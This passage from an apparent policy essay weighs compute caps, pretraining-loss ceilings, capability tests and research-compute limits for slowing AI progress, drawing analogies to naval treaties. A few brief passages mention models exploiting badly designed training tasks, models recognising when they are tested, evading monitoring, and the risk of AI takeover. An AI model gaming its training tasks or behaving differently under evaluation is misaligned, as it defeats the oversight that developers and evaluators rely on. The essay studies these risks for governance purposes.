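Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because the scale links many tests, researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. The study estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

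A single number cannot capture everything a model does. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that involved images. The American navy's General Board objected similarly to the yardstick for cruisers. Ho and colleagues accept that their scale is a simplification but point out that it broadly matches users' experience of which models are better.

The highest estimate is MIRI's, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI fitted a trend line to the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend is a 16-fold fall in required compute each year. An average across the scores, weighted by the author's judgement, gives a fall of about 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an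 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

One critic objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, mostly caused the result. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some score, the next efficient model to reach it looks like a huge advance. The author repeated the calculation without these two models. The median stayed at 16, while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause but still thought the method was unreliable, because the rates at individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold a year. The median is less sensitive to such extremes, so 16 is the safer of MIRI's two figures.

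MIRI's figures also measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A smaller model can learn from a larger model's output, and developers can work directly toward a result they know is possible. Under a cap that everyone obeyed, no one could train new large models for others to learn from, so catching up would probably be slower. The 16-fold rate is more relevant to a country or company outside the agreement that wanted to copy what the largest existing models can do. Some of the measured gain may also come from developers training their models to score well on the tests.

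At the other extreme, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates that efficiency rose only 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of a publicly known training method and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period and better methods for a 3.7-fold gain, or about 44-fold together. A run of 10²⁶ operations uses ten million times as much compute, and the tests were easy, so the estimate may understate progress in large models. It also leaves out whatever companies had discovered and kept secret. The finding on data is still relevant to a cap, because developers could go on improving their training text without using any more operations.

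### Anthropic's training runs in 2026

The most direct evidence from inside a developer is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for research. He also thought that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

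*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. If frontier models need so few operations, computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be large enough to train dangerous models. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the company was not simply moving compute into a stage it didn't count.

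In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then had cut the compute needed to about a third, so a developer would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match that model. Even if these guesses are wrong, Kaplan's statement covers only the typical Claude model of 2026, and the most capable one may have needed a good deal more.

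Anthropic's supply of compute also grew while it made this progress. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that must have gone to serving customers, but the company also had far more compute for experiments. Kaplan's figures are therefore good evidence that single training runs can stay fairly small while models improve, but much weaker evidence that algorithms would improve as quickly if the total supply of compute stopped growing.

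### A cap at 10²⁴ operations

Suppose governments forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and a developer wants to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Its methods have to become a hundred times more efficient. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years t satisfies rᵗ = 100, which gives

t = log 100 / log r

At a threefold yearly reduction, this comes to 4.2 years. The table gives the result for each estimate, including a 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, which is described below.

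| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Years to match today's 10²⁶ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Very small models, public data and methods, 2019-2025 | 1.9-fold | 7.3 |
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012-2023 | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of software tasks, including post-training | 3.5-fold (range 2 to 37) | 3.6 (range 6.9 to 1.3) |
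| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023-2025 | 16-fold | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023-2025 | 60-fold | 1.1 |

If these rates held, developers could therefore reproduce today's best models within a few years, even after a hundredfold cut in the size of training runs. Cutting the cap by another factor of ten would add 2.1 years to the delay at the threefold rate but only ten months at the 16-fold rate.

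Regulation already faces this problem in a milder form, because a compute threshold in a law usually triggers duties such as reporting rather than forbidding anything. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported a California law, SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that the higher threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the lower one would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 1.3 years of algorithmic progress.

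The table leaves out the growth in compute that a cap would prevent. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If it kept growing fourfold a year while algorithms improved threefold, developers without a cap would gain the equivalent of twelve times as much compute each year, and developers held at 10²⁴ operations would gain the equivalent of three times as much. After 4.2 years, better algorithms would have let the capped developers catch up with today's best model, but developers without a cap would have the equivalent of more than 30,000 times its training compute.

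That gap may be too large for the late 2020s, since Kaplan's figures suggest that bigger training runs have lately mattered less. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informal assessment, guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, with larger training runs and more spending on data making up the rest. If that is right, freezing training compute would directly remove less than 40 per cent of progress. It could remove more only by slowing the search for better algorithms.

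### How much compute algorithmic research needs

Researchers have found many important methods with very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or used in the models they built on. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. He then worked out which innovations would have been possible under caps of different sizes.

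About half of the algorithmic innovations studied would have been possible if researchers could use no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s, a common type of AI chip, would also have allowed about half. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow 25,000 times as many.

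Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Several were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers did not have to train a whole model to check that they worked. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, on machines as powerful as about fifty H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have prevented that test, but a cap on operations would not have.

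Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though he thinks they might work better combined with other measures. The study underestimates how much compute research needs because it counts only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and most of the later work needed to show that a method also helps very large models. It covers only pretraining and openly documented models. It also counts every innovation equally, so the half that could still have been developed under the caps could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

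Other features of the study make caps look more effective than they would be. Barnett assumes that researchers would have run the same experiments under a cap, but they could have run smaller ones and stopped the unpromising ones early. They might also have looked for methods that need less compute to develop. American ship designers responded similarly when the Washington treaty suddenly made weight scarce.

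The past may also be a poor guide, because research is using more compute. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the median number used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, it will reach 10²⁴ in 2028, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. But this figure is the sum of all the experiments in a paper. A cap of 10²⁴ operations on each training run would still let researchers run as many smaller experiments as their chips could handle, while a cap on their total operations would not.

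### What happens if research compute stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give more reason to think that a cap would slow algorithms down. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much adding experiments helps. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth in efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Each discovery raises A and so slows later percentage growth, unless E rises enough to make up for it. If compute for experiments were fixed, algorithms would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

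The model also links algorithms to the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in task length. They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. An AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A strict cap on compute would be much more severe than this slowdown in its growth.

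They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Task length rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, although the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. They do not consider this result decisive. The test also provides little evidence about how discoveries depend on experiments, which is the assumption that matters most for a cap, because it examines only how capability depends on training compute. Compute, research staff and investment all grew together in those years, so it is hard to separate their effects using the historical trend.

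With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth in task length by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Both versions leave out the possibility that AI systems could do enough research to speed up progress without more compute. That omission is harder to justify than it was in 2025, because AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that allows for such work:

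progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a developer that lost half its research compute would need about 1.8 times as much labour, human or AI, to keep up its rate of progress. A developer that lost nine-tenths would need 6.6 times as much. AI agents might supply that labour, but they also run on chips, so a cap on chips would limit them too.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI itself had caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Applying the same reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra research compute that Anthropic had good reason to buy once its researchers became more productive. The exponents in the formula are only one way to describe the relationship, but if research compute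 plays a large role, it would be harder for better algorithms to offset a cap on chips.

Barnett's findings and those of Whitfill and colleagues are compatible. Researchers under a cap might find many improvements that need little compute, as Barnett's list suggests, and still make slower progress each year as the easier ideas ran out. The effect would depend on what the cap covered. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of the compute a company uses for research and development. On that assumption, a cap on each training run would leave most of the other nine-tenths available for smaller experiments, and would free some of the compute that had gone into large runs. A cap on chips would limit the company's total compute.

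### Methods that work better at large scale

A low ceiling on each run could still reduce what developers gain from new methods, because some methods help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The Transformer's advantage over the design it replaced also grew with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues.

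Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed amount of compute, and thinks this effect would slow that improvement only slightly. In his example, a company's new model uses three times as much compute as the previous year's, and its new algorithms look about three times as efficient as the old ones. If the company tested them at the previous year's scale, they would be 2.5 times as efficient. At that yearly rate, the developer in the 10²⁴ example would need five years to catch up instead of 4.2.

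The loss could be greater under a strict cap. Davidson compares runs that differ by a factor of three, while a cap at 10²⁴ operations would hold developers to a hundredth of the compute in a 10²⁶ run. Methods that help only very large models would then be of little use, and developers would have difficulty discovering more of them. The low rate of progress that Patel and Han found at 10¹⁹ operations fits this explanation, but it could also reflect their omission of secret methods. But researchers who could no longer train large models would have more reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

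### Why ideas are harder to limit than ships

A developer that learns of a better method can use it without repeating the research. Barnett traced the origins of 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. In the 1920s, a navy that learned of a better cruiser design still had to spend several years and millions of dollars building each ship. Under a compute cap, one laboratory's discovery could weaken the limit for every developer, including those outside the agreement.

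Companies keep their best methods secret to prevent copying, which also makes it hard for an outside body to follow algorithmic progress. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic credited human research for a jump in capability with its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the details from the public. The article lists a larger training run as another likely cause, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

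Compute is easier to observe than algorithmic progress, because data centres and their power supplies are large physical installations. War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, suggests that an agreement could require data centre operators to hand over records of how they had used their facilities. Without such records, outsiders can still badly misjudge how much compute a developer has used. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained some earlier Claude models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered the estimate after Kaplan's disclosure. Any foreign navy that believed Japan's reported figures for the *Myoko* class underestimated the ships' weight. Records could correct an estimate of compute, but a count of operations would not show whether a developer had learned to use them better.

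Better methods also spread through a developer's models much faster than better designs spread through a fleet. A new cruiser design mostly helped ships not yet built, and old cruisers stayed in service for up to twenty years. A developer can use a better training method in its next run of any size. It can also improve models it has already trained, since fine-tuning and similar methods take far less compute than pretraining. A cap that covered only new training runs would therefore let developers keep improving models they had trained before it took effect. The Washington Treaty covered existing battleships too, and its signatories scrapped many of them.

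## How could a limit on AI development cover progress that training compute does not measure?

A cap on training compute would not cover progress from better algorithms, and depending on its definitions, it might not cover reinforcement learning or the research that AI systems do themselves. Between November 2025 and December 2026, AI researchers and two leading companies proposed four ways to cover more of this progress. Each proposal relies on at least one of the three ways the naval powers could repair a limit that no longer worked: adding categories, tightening definitions or meeting again to revise the treaty.

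| Proposed limit | Progress it would cover | What it would leave free | Naval counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falling compute threshold, with restrictions on research | Better training methods | Use of existing models | Review conference and a new category |
| A ceiling on pretraining performance | Better methods and data in pretraining | Reinforcement learning and inference | Tighter definition, like standard displacement |
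| A ceiling on tested capabilities | Gains from every stage of training | Untested abilities and unused discoveries | Tighter definition, based on what a ship was for |
| A ceiling on research's share of compute | Experiments and research by AI systems | Growth in total compute | Separate categories |

### A lower threshold and restrictions on research

The strictest proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It drafts a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far better than humans at every cognitive task until doing so is safe, which might take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is deliberately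 low. Among openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times as many.

The coalition could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the coalition would have to lower the ban threshold to 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year to hold the permitted capability steady. After a little over four years, the ban threshold would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins under the draft.

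The Washington treaty's provision for keeping up with technology was much slower. The treaty took effect in August 1923, and Article XXI required the United States to arrange a review conference after eight years, so the conference was due after August 1931. A power could request an earlier conference if it thought changed circumstances affected its security. Either way, the signatories could amend the treaty only by agreement.

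Eight years between conferences was reasonable for warships, which took years to build and improved slowly, but it would be far too long for algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3⁸, or about 6,600, between conferences. The naval powers met sooner than that to deal with cruisers, but the first conference failed and they needed a second. Scher and colleagues try to avoid such delays by having a small executive council make decisions, with the United States and China as its first members. Those two governments could still deadlock, as Britain and the United States did at Geneva.

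Lowering the threshold would also make the agreement harder to check. The draft bans groups of more than sixteen H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use for training. At half that rate, sixteen chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. If efficiency tripled each year, five or six chips could do the same work after one year, and one would be more than enough after three. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they consider undesirable and possibly unworkable.

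They therefore propose to restrict research as well, in Article VIII of the draft. They reason that capabilities come from both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also worry that algorithms could improve suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no threshold would cover it.

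Restricting research would add a category to the treaty, as the naval powers did for cruisers in 1930. Those powers limited ships but left their designers free to work on whatever they liked, whereas a treaty that restricts research has to cover people and ideas. The coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

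That last check is the most practical because it is done where developers have to use new ideas, but it would not catch much of the research itself. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s, and the draft allows twice that many outside monitored facilities. The estimate of how many people to watch also matters less once AI systems can do part of their work.

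The draft lets people use existing models and makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop development before anyone trained a model that could substantially automate AI research. They wrote that after that point governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures. Stopping in time looked more likely in 2025 than it does at the end of 2026, now that METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI.

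The most serious objection is that governments that centralise chips and track researchers could use the same powers against their citizens. Scher and colleagues concede the risk, but reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also think that a company or state in sole control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom far more. The second argument will persuade only those who already believe that superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

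### A ceiling on pretraining loss

Regulators could cover many algorithmic improvements without restricting research by limiting how good a model may become. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to set that limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and published the company's own loss figures along with the proposal.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

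L = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so loss is the same thing as log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. A better model has a lower loss.

Suppose one developer reaches a loss of 0.70 with 10²⁶ operations, and another reaches it with 10²⁵ because its methods are better. A compute cap between those two figures would stop only the first developer. A limit on how low the loss can go would apply equally to both, so neither could get around it with better pretraining methods.

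Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they go beyond it. One example would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. More limits would follow the first. The naval holiday, by contrast, ended on a fixed date whether or not relations between the powers had improved.

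Loss has recently been falling much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. A developer would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but only about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on the next limit.

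The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, in which case the company was partly catching up. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits that explanation. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that its code sample was small.

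Comparing models from different laboratories is harder than comparing models from the same one. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the one that divides it into 120 tokens has a loss per token of 0.75, and the one that divides it into 150 has a loss per token of 0.60. The second model looks much closer to the limit but is no better. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular distortion.

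The naval powers used standard displacement as a common way to weigh ships. Developers would also need a common text to test their models on, since OpenAI's code is private and may resemble OpenAI's training data more than a rival's. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could assemble one fairly easily. Pachocki does not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

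A developer under a ceiling would want its model to look worse than it was, just as Japan wanted its cruisers to look lighter. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot this trick, but a company could worsen its model's loss in subtler ways. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Even honest auditors might disagree about what counts as cheating if a company had changed how its model divided text into tokens, or trained it to predict several tokens at once.

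A ceiling on loss would also let companies keep finding better methods that they could not yet use. If someone stole these methods, or the companies abandoned the limit, capabilities could jump. Japan's *Mogami* class was a small naval example, since its designers left room for 8-inch turrets that the navy fitted once no treaty applied. Larsen and colleagues reply that the years gained before such a jump could still outweigh the time lost to faster progress afterwards, and that governments might lift the limit gradually. They support the ceiling but would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too.

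### Reinforcement learning outside the ceiling

The largest gap in a ceiling on loss is that it does not cover training after pretraining. Kaplan raised this in his reply to Pachocki on 4 December 2026, using scores from Anthropic's capability index. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A third, o3, had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

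A limit on how low a model's loss can go could block the weaker of two models and allow the stronger. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137, so a tightening limit would have blocked it first. The Washington treaty similarly counted a lightly armed cruiser slightly over 10,000 tons as a capital ship, but not a powerful one just under that weight.

A version of the cruiser problem already exists in AI, though no limit caused it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models once used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. From about September 2024, new methods made later training much more productive, so developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million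 on later training could match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training. A ceiling on loss would give companies another reason to rely more on later training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a ceiling on pretraining loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other improvements, so the share of progress that continued under the ceiling could well be larger.

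Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Such systems could then help build better ones despite the ceiling. Larsen and colleagues therefore consider the ceiling incomplete, but they would still adopt it unless it crowded out better measures.

Kaplan is also concerned about safety. During reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit a badly designed practice task instead of doing what its developers wanted. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of these tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Maurer considered the cruiser race less dangerous than the battleship race it partly replaced. Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would instead move AI competition into reinforcement learning, the riskier form of training.

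### Tests of finished models

A limit could instead depend on what a model can do after all its training. Kaplan proposes continuing to track loss while also measuring the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing the finished model would capture gains from reinforcement learning and better data as well as from pretraining, however much compute they took.

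The naval powers made a similar change in 1930, when they redefined aircraft carriers by purpose instead of size, which closed the loophole that Japan had designed the *Ryujo* to use. But a single index would have the same weakness as the cruiser yardstick, because a model with a modest average could still be dangerously good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. Separate ceilings for the most dangerous abilities would cover only those that someone had thought to test, and Pachocki expects new capabilities that current tests may not cover.

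Independent evaluators would have to run the tests or at least repeat some of them. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could disclose whether its findings depended on material the company had removed, but readers could not check that material themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

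The tests are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate would take a skilled person. For the best public models, that length has reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and it is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Evaluators would have to write tasks of that length and pay skilled people to attempt them, and a new test might be out of date within months. Models are also becoming better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result might not predict how they behave in use.

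Kaplan's combination of measures is a partial answer. Loss is easy to measure and helps researchers forecast how strong a model will become, so it could give warning before the finished model is ready to test. A company might try to make its model's loss look better or worse than it is, but distorting several measures at once would be harder.

Even a perfect test would come late, because a company has to build a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop training before that point. Kaplan would combine the measurements with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under it, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait for some time before using it to develop stronger AI. The model would still exist, but evaluators would have time to examine it before it sped up research.

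### A ceiling on the share of compute used for research

The last proposal returns to limiting compute, but covers much more of it than a limit on training compute would. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the percentage of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research by more than two-thirds. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, and the rest goes to safeguards and other research.

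| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The figures do not add up to exactly 100. The totals for capabilities are slightly higher, at 66 and 20 per cent, apparently because some customer use also produces training data.

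This limit would cover small experiments, failed attempts, reinforcement learning and AI agents doing research, most of which a cap on single training runs would miss. It would not cover an idea that needed almost no computing. It resembles the 1930 treaty's sub-categories for cruisers and its 16 per cent share for large destroyers, except that those applied within a fixed total tonnage, while a company under this limit could keep buying chips.

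Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting research to 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress once AI can improve itself, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share from 66 to 15 per cent divides research compute by 4.4. If the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level after about 13 months and remain about 13 months behind where it would have been without the limit. By Tadepalli's formula, the initial cut would roughly halve the rate of progress, assuming the same amount of labour.

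Larsen and Dean say that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, and mention MIRI's agreement as one possibility.

To show that it stayed within the ceiling, a company would log every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours the job used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. An outside auditor would verify a summary of the log. The longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, acknowledges that this basic method would not be robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat.

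A company could run research on chips that it left out of the log, or record research as work for customers. Some customers do not let the company keep their data, so auditors would have trouble confirming what those jobs were. The company could also train new models on the answers its existing models gave to customers. Safety research can also be hard to separate from other research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company could report that work as safety research.

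Dean and Larsen reply that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using the permitted 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent. That would exceed the limit by two-fifths, compared with about an eighth for Japan's *Myoko* class. But 21 per cent would still be far below the 66 per cent in Dean and Larsen's example.

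A different objection is that companies could make AI safer without cutting capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In one version of the model, taking the compute from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, and also cutting capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions, including limits on how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed. The comparison also does not count one benefit of delay, which Larsen and Dean want partly to give governments time to act.

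The ceiling on research compute could be combined with Amodei's idea of delaying the use of new models in research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that such a ceiling works about as well as a delay, or slightly better, and they would ideally use both. The ceiling would slow research at once, and a lasting delay would keep companies from immediately using each new model to develop the next.

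Delays of this kind also need good records of compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could secretly use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore wants companies to begin verified reporting before a limit is set. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of how it divides its compute, and figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI. The naval powers did not have to report new cruisers to one another until 1930. By then they had begun 48 with guns of about 8 inches.
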